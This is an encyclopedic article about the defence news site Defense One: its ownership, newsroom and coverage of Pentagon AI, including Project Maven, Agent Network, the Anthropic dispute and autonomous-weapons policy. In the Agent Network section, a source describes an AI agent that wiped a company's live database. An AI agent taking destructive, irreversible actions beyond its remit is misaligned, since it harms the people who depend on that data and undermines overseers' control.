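# Defense One and its reporting on military AI and autonomy policy

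## What Defense One is, who owns it and who writes it

Defense One is a free news website about US defence and international security. It has published from Washington since July 2013 and belongs to GovExec, a company that runs news sites, events and a market-intelligence business for government officials and the contractors who sell to them. Defense One describes its intended readers as "military and security professionals, stakeholders, and citizens". Its staff page listed seven journalists in February 2026.

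Defense One has a newsroom of only seven, but its reporting matters to people who follow military AI because so little about the subject is public. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for the use of its model Claude, and the military would not explain exactly how it used such models. Patrick Tucker, Defense One's science and technology editor, reported that Claude was one of only two large generative models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and that replacing it could take a year or longer. His findings ran in the site's daily newsletter, *The D Brief* (2026), the morning after the refusal.

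Defense One is mostly trade press, meaning it is written for people who work in one industry or branch of government. Such outlets usually depend on money from that industry's suppliers. But Marcus Weisgerber, for years its business editor, described the site in *I'm terrible at goodbyes* (Weisgerber, 2024) as "basically a hybrid of a general-interest and trade publication", where he could cover some issues in depth and others at a high level.

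Several Pentagon terms recur in Defense One's AI coverage. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017 to find objects in drone video using machine learning, and the Maven Smart System grew out of it. According to DefenseScoop, a competing site, the programme led to AI systems that now operate in every branch of the US military. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) dates from 2018 and became part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A June 2026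 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, ordered a review of the directive.

### The launch

Atlantic Media, the Washington company that published *The Atlantic* and *National Journal*, announced Defense One in May 2013. The company promised a "digital-first media brand" for defence leaders, planned events from the start, and named Kevin Baron as executive editor (Atlantic Media, 2013). It assigned the launch to a division, Government Executive Media Group, whose oldest title, *Government Executive*, covers the daily business of the federal government.

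Baron came from *Foreign Policy*, where he wrote a Pentagon blog called E-Ring. Before that he had covered the Pentagon for *Stars and Stripes* and spent five years as an investigative reporter in the *Boston Globe*'s Washington bureau. He had won two George Polk Awards and was vice president of the Pentagon Press Association. He had not yet been an editor, which came up in his interview with the trade magazine Adweek, *Defense One's Kevin Baron on Breaking the NatSec Silos*. He also argued there that Pentagon reporters could no longer assume they would lead the coverage of a war.

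Baron's July letter to readers, *Welcome to Defense One*, started from the end of the "post-9/11 decade of war" and named four subjects the site would cover: the threats that occupied the US military, the politics of security at home and abroad, the management of the government's largest agencies, and "the influence of rapidly advancing technology on defense strategy". Technology came last, and the letter does not mention artificial intelligence. Baron used his boldest language, "nothing is sacred", to describe Ideas, the site's commentary channel.

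By the site's first anniversary, Baron had hired Tucker to cover technology and Molly O'Toole to cover politics, and had brought in Ben Watson as news editor. According to his anniversary memo, which Adweek printed in *Atlantic Media's Defense One Celebrates One-Year Anniversary Since Launch* (2014), the staff had grown from three to six, monthly traffic had reached a record 800,000 page views from nearly 600,000 unique visitors, and the newsletters had more than 63,000 subscribers. Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, had given a live interview at the site's first summit, four months after the launch.

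By March 2023 the site drew "well over a million page views each month", according to GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023). If this figure and the earlier one measure the same thing, traffic had grown, but not enormously, in nearly nine years. Both figures come from the publisher, and the 2023 page ends by inviting companies to pay to be part of the anniversary. GovExec also claimed that page views for the technology and policy channels had risen tenfold in the previous year, but didn't give the starting number. The page quotes an Army colonel, a chief of staff in Army strategic operations, saying that Army leaders read and cite Defense One more than any other publication. This is one officer's testimonial in a sales document, but it does show which readers the company most wants.

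The same page has Baron's fullest account of how he edited. "Defense One's mantra is to cover the future of defense," he told the interviewer. He recalled that security still centred on the Pentagon when the site launched; ten years later, the site was also covering computing, supply chains, abortion politics and partisan propaganda. He was equally proud of its access to defence secretaries and service chiefs and its reporting from the ground in Syria. He thought the site had exposed, among other things, "the overzealous technology goals of the defense machine".

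One of Baron's stories shows the kind of influence he wanted. John Allen, a retired general who had commanded the war in Afghanistan, wrote an opinion piece for the site urging the destruction of the Islamic State. According to Baron, Allen later told him that he had handed President Obama a printed copy in the Oval Office.

### The change of owner in 2020

On 17 March 2020, the private equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners, which invests in information and marketing businesses, joined with Peter Goldstone to buy a controlling stake in Government Executive Media Group from Atlantic Media, according to GovExec's *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020). Goldstone, a former president of the group who had since run the business publisher Hanley Wood, became chairman of the board. Atlantic Media's owner, David Bradley, had owned the group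 since 1997. He kept a seat on the board and remained what the release called a "prominent investor". The release did not give the price or the exact size of the stake. MediaPost's *Atlantic Media's Government Executive Media Group Sells Controlling Stake* reported the deal in the same terms.

Defense One was one of four titles in the group, alongside *Government Executive*, *Nextgov* and *Route Fifty*, and the group had run it since its launch. The buyers took control of the group, which later shortened its name to GovExec. Short accounts often say, wrongly, that Atlantic Media sold Defense One to GovExec. Bradley also stayed, so even saying that Atlantic Media sold it needs qualification.

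The management hardly changed after the sale. Tim Hartman, who was president of the group when he announced Baron's hiring in 2013, was chief executive at the time of the sale and still held that post in February 2026, when GovExec (2026) announced senior appointments. GovExec mentioned no new owner in that announcement, and Defense One's staff page still listed Goldstone as chairman that month.

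One of those appointments made Frank Konkel, editor-in-chief of all GovExec's titles since February 2024, executive vice president for strategy as well. In the new post he is to help shape the company's "enterprise growth agenda". Konkel, who ranks above Defense One's own editor, therefore has both commercial and editorial duties. GovExec now calls itself a "sales and marketing intelligence company".

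### The newsroom since 2023

Baron left in 2023, having served since the launch in 2013 (Government Executive, *Author Archive*). In October 2023 GovExec reorganised the newsroom. In *Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team* (2023), it promised more attention to AI, the Pentagon's computer systems, space and the individual armed services. AI was first on that list, though the 2013 welcome letter had not mentioned it.

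Bradley Peniston, deputy editor since 2015, became executive editor. He had helped launch Military.com, had been managing editor of *Defense News* and had edited *Armed Forces Journal*. Weisgerber became editorial director and kept his business beat. Tucker was to run more long-form reporting and events, including Genius Machines, a quarterly series on what AI might do for military operations. The announcement lists eight journalists in all.

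By February 2026 the number had fallen from eight to seven. Weisgerber and the two staff reporters, Audrey Decker and Sam Skove, had left, and two newcomers had joined. Peniston was still executive editor (Government Executive also gave him that title in May 2026), Jennifer Hlad was managing editor, and Watson was senior multimedia editor. Tucker covered science and technology, and Lauren C. Williams covered business. Of the newcomers, Thomas Novelly covers air and space warfare (GovExec, *Award-Winning Journalist Thomas Novelly Joins Defense One as Senior Reporter*), and Meghann Myers covers the ground forces (GovExec, *Defense One Taps Military Reporter Meghann Myers to Lead Land-Warfare Coverage*).

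Nobody on that list covers AI full time. Reporters on several beats write about it, and the same Pentagon system can be a technology, contract or Army story depending on who covers it first.

### Tucker, Weisgerber and Williams

Tucker writes most of the AI policy coverage. Before joining Defense One, he spent nine years as deputy editor of *The Futurist*, and in 2014 he published *The Naked Future*, a book about life in a world that anticipates people's moves. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *Patrick Tucker* lists AI, big data, predictive analytics, nanotechnology, climate change and demography among the subjects he covers.

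Government Executive's *Author Archive* displays twenty Tucker stories, four of which have AI or ChatGPT in the headline. Two cover White House directives on AI, one for national-security agencies and one on AI safety across government. Another reports that the Pentagon's AI chief was "scared to death" of ChatGPT while other defence leaders were keener to use such tools, and the last is about generative AI that searches satellite photographs. Government Executive, a sister title, picked the twenty for readers in the civil service, so they are a poor measure of how much he writes on AI for Defense One. They do show that he is interested in what the rules require and whether anyone inside the system is worried. An article on Route Fifty's *Author Archive* presents falling public trust in AI as a national-security problem.

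Weisgerber covered the business side of defence. His first story for the site appeared on 23 September 2014. In April 2016 Baron promoted him to global business editor and asked him to expand coverage of the defence industry. *Defense One names global business editor* (Roush, 2016) reproduces Baron's memo. Weisgerber wrote more than 350 editions of a weekly business newsletter and won a Neal Award, a prize for business journalism, for his coverage of the replacement of Air Force One. He contributed to the AI coverage mainly through the early stories on Project Maven.

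Weisgerber's farewell column shows that he left Defense One in January 2024, a little over nine years after his first story there, though some sources say he stayed ten. He joined Invariant, a Washington communications firm, to counsel "defense, technology, AI and business clients" on matters such as media strategy, according to O'Dwyer's *invariant snags top defense reporter* (2024). He has since returned to reporting. Roush (2025), in *WSJ hires Weisgerber to cover national security*, announced his move to the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025. These moves give no reason to doubt his work at Defense One, but they show how easily a reporter can go between covering defence companies and advising them.

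His post stayed empty for a while, and a staff list from after his departure, which still includes Decker and Skove, shows no business editor. Williams eventually took the job. She had joined in July 2022 as a senior editor, after covering cyber security and defence for *FCW*, a federal technology title, and the 2023 reorganisation put her in charge of defence IT. *Williams named biz editor at Defense One* (Roush, 2025) reported the promotion in December 2025. She was still writing the weekly newsletter on 25 November 2026, when *Defense Business Brief* (Williams, 2026) covered warship building and drones.

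Her AI stories tend to be about software that the services have bought and must now run. Nextgov's *Author Archive* lists stories on the Army's generative AI workspace for office work and its cloud-computing bills, and on the Army's ten-year agreement with the data company Palantir, worth up to $10 billion. She has also written about Navy operations centres that collect more sensor data than their officers can read, and about a pause in the development of Advana, the Pentagon's main data-analytics tool. Little of this makes headlines elsewhere, but it is useful to anyone who wants to know whether a system the Pentagon has announced is in use and what it costs.

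### The D Brief and Defense One Radio

Many readers first see this reporting in The D Brief, which Watson writes with Peniston. A fairly typical issue, from Friday 27 February 2026, opens with Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude to conduct mass surveillance of US citizens or guide fully autonomous weapons. Watson quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon spokesman's ultimatum, which would expire at 5:01 pm that day. He also quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, who had called Amodei "a liar" on Twitter.

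Between the quotations, Tucker explains why Claude got onto classified networks before its rivals. A defence official told him that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Tucker also lists what removing Claude would involve. Operators would have to rework the data they feed into their models, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies that also rely on Claude, and check that any replacement behaved as expected.

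Three links to other outlets follow, one of them to a *Wall Street Journal* story on officials' alarm about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. The issue then covers a laser that shot down a government drone over Texas, and fighting between Pakistan and Afghanistan. Most items in the newsletter summarise other people's journalism, with a good deal of Watson's own voice. For AI items based on Defense One's own reporting, the linked article is a better source to cite than the newsletter.

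The podcast, Defense One Radio, is also Watson's. It began in spring 2018 as a weekly show, but its first 200 episodes averaged about one a fortnight. The guest on the second episode was Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons. He returned for episode 200 in December 2025, by then executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and explained the global AI arms race, from drone warfare to the technology contest with China (Defense One, 2025). Other guests come from the same circle of Washington strategists. In February 2026 Defense One invited Peter W. Singer and August Cole, of the think tanks New America and the Atlantic Council. In November 2026 the site added another series, Defense One Futures, whose first episode was titled "Robot Wars".

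## Reporting on AI programmes inside the Pentagon

Defense One covered Project Maven within weeks of the programme's founding in 2017. It followed the Google employees' protest against Maven in 2018 and returned to the programme in 2026, when Maven software had spread through the armed forces. Robert Work, who founded Maven, was deputy defence secretary until July 2017, and Defense One was reporting his ideas about military AI well before the programme existed.

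### The Third Offset

Work's Third Offset Strategy was a plan to keep the US military ahead of Russia and China through technology, above all AI and autonomy. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) covers a May 2016 talk at the Atlantic Council in which he explained the strategy's two main terms. Human-machine collaboration means that a computer helps a person make better decisions, and combat teaming means that crewed and uncrewed vehicles fight together. Work said he had in mind Iron Man rather than the Terminator, meaning a machine that makes a human more powerful but leaves the human in control. The site files this article under its Defense Systems channel and may have imported it later, so it is weak evidence of what Defense One's own reporters were covering in 2016.

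Defense One's *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots* (2015) reports a speech by Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work. Work quoted Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, who thought a fully robotic unit might soon fight on its own. Work hypothesised that authoritarian governments will drift towards full automation because they distrust their own people, while America's advantage is its people. His only evidence was a Soviet plan for an automated system to find and strike targets.

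The reporter did not challenge the hypothesis, and illustrated the threat with a Russian tank maker's promise of prototypes within two years and a display of armed robots in Beijing. Announcements like these are better evidence of what a manufacturer hopes to sell than of what an army can do. But the story ends with Gill Pratt, a former roboticist at the Pentagon research agency DARPA, who had told Defense One that summer that the chance of a machine making a bad situation much worse outweighed the benefit of letting it fire.

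### Maven's first year

Weisgerber interviewed Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general in charge of Maven, in May 2017, a month after Work set it up. Government Executive, a sister site, also ran the interview, as *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission*. Analysts of drone video were spending 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks such as staring at the screen and typing what they saw into spreadsheets, and about 60 per cent of the footage showed nothing useful because the aircraft was in transit. Shanahan wanted software that would find the parts with activity and label what was in them. He promised to field something by the end of the year, and needed Congress to approve a transfer of $70 million.

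Shanahan said he wanted to solve one manageable problem, show early wins and "then start to open Pandora's box". The later uses he named included logistics, communications and targeting.

The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work's founding memo of 26 April, confirms Weisgerber's account of the first task, the choice of director and the plan to move on to other kinds of intelligence work. Two details differ. Weisgerber described three phases of 90 days each, but the memo attaches "90-day sprints" only to the last step, putting the algorithms into existing programmes. Weisgerber also opened with the more dramatic claim that the Pentagon wanted computers to be "leading the hunt" for Islamic State militants, whereas Work had asked for technology to "augment or automate" the processing of video.

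Shanahan had kept his promise by December. The follow-up, which Government Executive also ran as *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*, describes a trial at an undisclosed site in the Middle East, using video from a small ScanEagle drone. The software put boxes around objects, classified them and tracked them. A second system, Minotaur, placed them on a map, and analysts corrected the mistakes. The computer correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and around 80 per cent after little more than a week. The team of 12 had refined the algorithm six times in about eight days.

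These are unusually concrete numbers for a military AI programme, but they are hard to interpret. Weisgerber does not say who measured them, how many objects the test included, or whether both figures came from the same footage. The only person he quotes is Shanahan, who ran the project.

He also didn't say what types of error the software made. If it drew 100 boxes and labelled 80 correctly, the team could call that 80 per cent even if another 100 people and cars had crossed the screen unmarked. The team could also report 80 per cent if the software found 80 of the 100 objects present but drew boxes around 50 bushes. An analyst would have to treat these systems differently, because the first misses many objects while the second wastes time on false detections and might lead the analyst to mistake a bush for a suspect. A single percentage also doesn't show whether the software was good at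 identifying buildings but bad at identifying people.

The improvement may also have been partly specific to the new location. Shanahan said the team had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of archived video, and that the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. If the team refined the software on local scenes and then tested it on similar ones, some of the gain would disappear at the next location. Without a figure for analysts working alone, we also cannot tell how much help 80 per cent was. The story does establish that the Pentagon had put the software into operational use within eight months, and that the software needed retuning on arrival.

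### The Google protest

Weisgerber reported that Maven used commercial technology and that Shanahan had been recruiting help in Silicon Valley, but he named no contractor in either story. Gizmodo, a technology news site, revealed that Google was working on Maven. About 3,100 Google employees then signed a letter asking the company to stop the work.

Defense One's main contribution, in April 2018, concerned a different contract. JEDI was a plan to move much of the Pentagon's data to one commercial cloud provider, for as much as $10 billion over a decade. *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon's Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018) reported that Google wanted the contract and had hidden its interest from its workers. The article also included an account of a staff meeting that week, at which Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, promised ethical principles before any further work of Maven's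 kind. She ruled out building weapons but did not define the term. Fortune (2018) repeated this account for a business readership and credited Defense One.

The reporter relied heavily on unnamed sources on both sides. A senior defence official called Google's AI research its "key differentiator", its staff's doubts "baggage", and Maven a "pathfinder" for more work together. Several Google employees also talked to the site, which paraphrased them rather than quoting them. They were surprised to learn of the JEDI bid, and expected colleagues to object to cloud services that supported combat even indirectly. The site included little of the argument behind that objection.

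The reporter did challenge the official line, however. Gen. Steve Wilson, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, had said that Maven was "not using machines in a targeting function", but the reporter included the senior official's view that Maven was more than Google or the Pentagon had admitted. Shanahan's remark about targeting from the year before would have been stronger evidence, because it was on the record and in Defense One's own archive, but the reporter did not use it.

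Work had left government by the time he answered the protesters in June, at Defense One's technology summit. Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports his argument that employees who feared their work might take lives should ask whether it might save 500 American lives. He also complained that they had not objected to Google's AI centre in China, whose results he was sure the Chinese military would use. The story usefully discloses that Work had joined the advisory board of Govini, a data company.

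Work's figure of 500 was only a supposition, and two members of a later panel questioned his reasoning. Heather Roff of Cambridge University said that counting lives saved hides a technology's wider effects, including the aid that a multinational company may give other countries. Christina Monaco of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked how anyone would count the lives saved by avoiding an action. Two other speakers were closer to Work's view. One of them, Capt. Sean Heritage, called the protesters "a small number". He was acting head of DIUx, the Pentagon office that works with technology start-ups and is now the Defense Innovation Unit. The story quotes no Google employee, and its headline presents Work's side.

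Both 2018 stories also mistakenly call Maven an Air Force programme, in almost identical words. Work's memo had placed it under the undersecretary of defence for intelligence, and Weisgerber reported this correctly in 2017.

Google did not renew the Maven contract, but it later worked with the Pentagon again. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune that May, compared the company's 2018 retreat with a new Pentagon deal and concluded that its employees had lost much of their power to stop such work.

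### From the JAIC to the CDAO

Maven also established Shanahan's career in AI. *Project Maven Overseer Will Lead Pentagon's New AI Center* (Tucker, 2018) reported on 14 December 2018 that he would run the JAIC. Tucker's sources were Pentagon officials speaking on background, meaning he could use what they said but not name them, and other people with direct knowledge. Within a week, Pomerleau (2018) confirmed the appointment with several officials for C4ISRNET, a competing publication, and credited Defense One with reporting it first.

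Tucker was less exact about the new centre's powers, telling Defense One readers that it had "a hand in everything the Pentagon creates related to AI". But Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) had reported in June that projects under $15 million would stay with the individual services and agencies. Tucker also reported that officials considered Maven "a huge success", but he added no figures to the two from the previous December.

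The JAIC at first reported to the Pentagon's chief information officer, but its successor, the CDAO, began at a higher level in the department. Reilly (2022), in *DOD taps Lyft's Craig Martell to be CDAO*, reported that Martell, the first permanent chief, would answer to the deputy secretary and take command of the JAIC. Martell had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft. He was also the AI chief who was scared of ChatGPT in Tucker's story, so the early caution that Defense One reported came from the head of the Pentagon's own AI office.

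On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the office down a level, placing it under the undersecretary for research and engineering. CDAO (2025) said the change would speed up the adoption of AI. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), some analysts warned that the move could bury AI work inside a larger organisation, while Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting deputy chief, said it was already helping his staff work faster. MeriTalk reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth named Cameron Stanley as chief on 12 January 2026. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services and had worked at the Pentagon before. He was still speaking for the Pentagon on AI in late September.

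The change matters for reading Defense One's 2026 stories because the Pentagon's AI chief now works under Emil Michael, the official who led the public attack on Anthropic.

### Maven and the Agent Network in 2026

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, does far more than the software Shanahan tested. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that vision models mark possible targets in live drone or satellite video with a yellow box. A user can then select a target, see which weapons are nearby and compare the options, for instance by time to strike. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Google's employees had objected to software that marked objects for an analyst to look at, and the new system also helps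 users choose a weapon.

In March 2026 the Pentagon set out to make Maven a programme of record with its own stable funding, according to an internal memo reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every regional command was already using Maven.

Defense One covered this growth on 9 September in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The article reports a claim by Stanley, the official responsible for the programme, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The count is loose, and Croxton quotes nobody else. He raises a concern about bottlenecks in approval but does not ask how often the system is wrong or who checks for errors.

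A month before Croxton's story, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command had used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. They warned that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates could lead operators to defer to the machine too readily. A week after the story, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting might move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Harper (2026) then reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* how widely the military had adopted Maven, though the figure doesn't show how well the system works.

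Defense One was more sceptical in June, when the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) meant to scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are the main contractors. Its article *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* includes the Pentagon's assurance that the tools do not select or strike targets on their own. The reporter also consulted three people outside the programme.

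Vishal Sikka makes the most technical objection. (The story wrongly calls him a former chief executive of SAP; he was its technology chief and later ran Infosys.) Large language models do a limited amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, that they process. Sikka cites the time-hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science that some problems need more steps than a given limit allows. He argues that if a task needs more steps than the model has available, the model's answer cannot be reliable. This is a fair point about a model that must answer at once, but it is weaker against agents, which can write out long chains of working and hand calculations to ordinary software. The theorem also does not show how often an agent will misread an intelligence report. Defense One presents the argument without these qualifications.

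Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs and edits *The Agent Times*, thought the speed was real but worried about supervision. He described a company whose agent had wiped a live database. An unnamed Pentagon intelligence security official said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The story's last sentence goes further: "Governing all of them will be nearly impossible." The story prints it without quotation marks or attribution, so a reader cannot tell whether this is the official's opinion or the reporter's.

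The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight in the press release behind the story, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Stanley said in the same release that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. Defense One left out both statements. Neither the release nor the story gives an error rate, so readers in 2026 had less information about errors than Weisgerber's readers had in 2017. Agent Network was one of seven priority projects due to give first demonstrations by July, and Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed that deadline.

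### Generative AI and the dispute with Anthropic

After Martell's early worries, Defense One's coverage of generative AI moved towards products and contracts, as in Williams's stories on the Army's AI workspace and its agreement with Palantir. Warnings still appear, sometimes in stories about products. *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (April 2026) cites a growing body of research on "unpredictable and dangerous behaviors" in agents built from well-known language models. The story is mainly about WarClaw, an agent that the start-up Edgerunner AI trained on military tasks. The warning may well be right, but Edgerunner also uses it to sell its product.

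In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) reported on 31 August that the Pentagon had added two more well-known models to GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI service, which already offered Google's.

The Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon argues that a supplier able to influence a model the military depends on is itself a security risk, while Anthropic argues that the government punished it for speaking out.

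Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won in court. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, with the majority accepting the security argument. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

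Defense One's most useful reporting on the dispute was Tucker's work on how hard Claude would be to replace. The military's reliance on Claude soon became clear during the campaign against Iran, when Kane and Chaudhry say Central Command was using it through Maven. They also say it was the only frontier model cleared for the most highly classified networks before 1 May, when the Pentagon raised the number of approved suppliers to eight. Tucker had counted two models on classified networks in February, but he may have included networks at lower levels of classification.

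His estimate that replacement could take a year or longer now looks too high. DefenseScoop later reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, about eight months after the refusal. If it met that date, Tucker's sources overestimated how long removing Claude would take, though they were right that it was deeply embedded.

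## Reporting on autonomous weapons and the rules for military AI

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for two purposes, one of which was fully autonomous weapons. US policy allows the military to build such weapons, which surprises many people, including some officers, and Defense One has reported that it does not. The policy, Directive 3000.09, is public, so anyone can check Defense One's stories about autonomy against it.

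### The terms of Directive 3000.09

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon that picks and attacks its own targets as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to impact.

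The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks without picking out every vehicle, but "any tank of this model" is not specific enough. A drone that searches an area for tanks of one model and attacks those it finds is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model and the area.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The drone's commander might satisfy the rule before launch by judging that the area contains enemy tanks and no civilians. So the Pentagon does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, a person who approves each attack.

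The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires three officials to approve a weapon before formal development begins: the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering (Emil Michael's post during the dispute with Anthropic) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the undersecretary for acquisition replacing Michael. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it will break off the engagement or request more input from its operator. They also look at the testing and the legal review.

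Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels, again by firing only at equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

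The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Laboratory work and field experiments are exempt, so in early 2023 the review did not cover the Air Force's drone wingmen or the Navy's experimental unmanned ships, as Breaking Defense (2023) explained.

A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department will not discuss the review of any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) found that the department was still sharing little information. Reporters usually cannot find out whether officials have applied the published rules to the weapon they are covering.

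### Checking the stories against the directive

Tucker (2014), in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, reported that the Office of Naval Research would give researchers at five universities $7.5 million over five years to explore how to build a sense of right and wrong into autonomous robots. Andrew Sullivan's blog, The Dish, quoted a passage from the story in *Can You Teach A Robot Right From Wrong?* (2014). In that passage, Tucker wrote that the US military "prohibits lethal fully autonomous robots", then cited the 2012 directive.

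The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) contained no such ban. It had the same standard of appropriate human judgement as the current text, and it allowed the Pentagon to develop a lethal autonomous weapon if senior officials approved it. Tucker was right in his next sentence that a semi-autonomous robot that loses contact with its operator may not go on to pick new targets. But his readers would have thought that the policy had settled the matter, when it left the decision to senior officials.

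Many people inside the Pentagon also misunderstood its policy on autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a human to be involved in the decision to fire. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many of his Pentagon colleagues believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, while outside campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them.

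The 2023 revision was partly an attempt to clear this up. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and considered the policy inadequate for that reason. The Pentagon added its AI ethics principles, the exemption for weapons that protect drones, and a working group that advises on which weapons need approval. Scharre (2023), the podcast guest mentioned in the first section, highlighted the working group in his notes on the new text and otherwise found many minor edits. Older Defense One stories that described the 2012 rules accurately are therefore still a fair guide to the current ones.

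The site's June 2026 Agent Network story is better than the 2014 one because it includes the Pentagon's assurance that people still choose the targets, which is what matters under the directive. Software that suggests targets but leaves the choice to a commander does not make a weapon autonomous, so the directive does not require a senior review. The distinction matters less if operators defer to the machine, as Kane and Chaudhry feared. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

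### NSPM-11 and the 2026 revision

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. In it, he gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS noted that the directive had never had a fixed schedule before.

Trump gave few instructions about the content of the update. The Pentagon is to adopt AI with deliberation and keep it within the chain of command, and the update must fit the memo's wider policy of faster adoption, controllable systems and accountable commanders. The memo defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and does not use the phrase "human judgment".

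Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or made commanders less able to exercise judgement over force. A Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

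The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's plans for drone forces in some detail on 2 December without mentioning one. This is weak evidence, since officials could have finished a text and kept it internal. Until a new version comes out, the 2023 text is the one to check stories against.

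Most of the early attention went to a different part of the memo, which orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the memo's central demand is that no supplier be able to disable or materially change a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, saw "no other interpretation" than that the memo came from the Anthropic dispute (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

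NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. Despite their different language, both presidents wanted agencies to use more AI. The full title of Biden's memorandum, recorded in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, includes "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Fulfill National Security Objectives". But his memorandum also listed forbidden uses, and it barred agencies from taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That safeguard now depends on other laws and policies.

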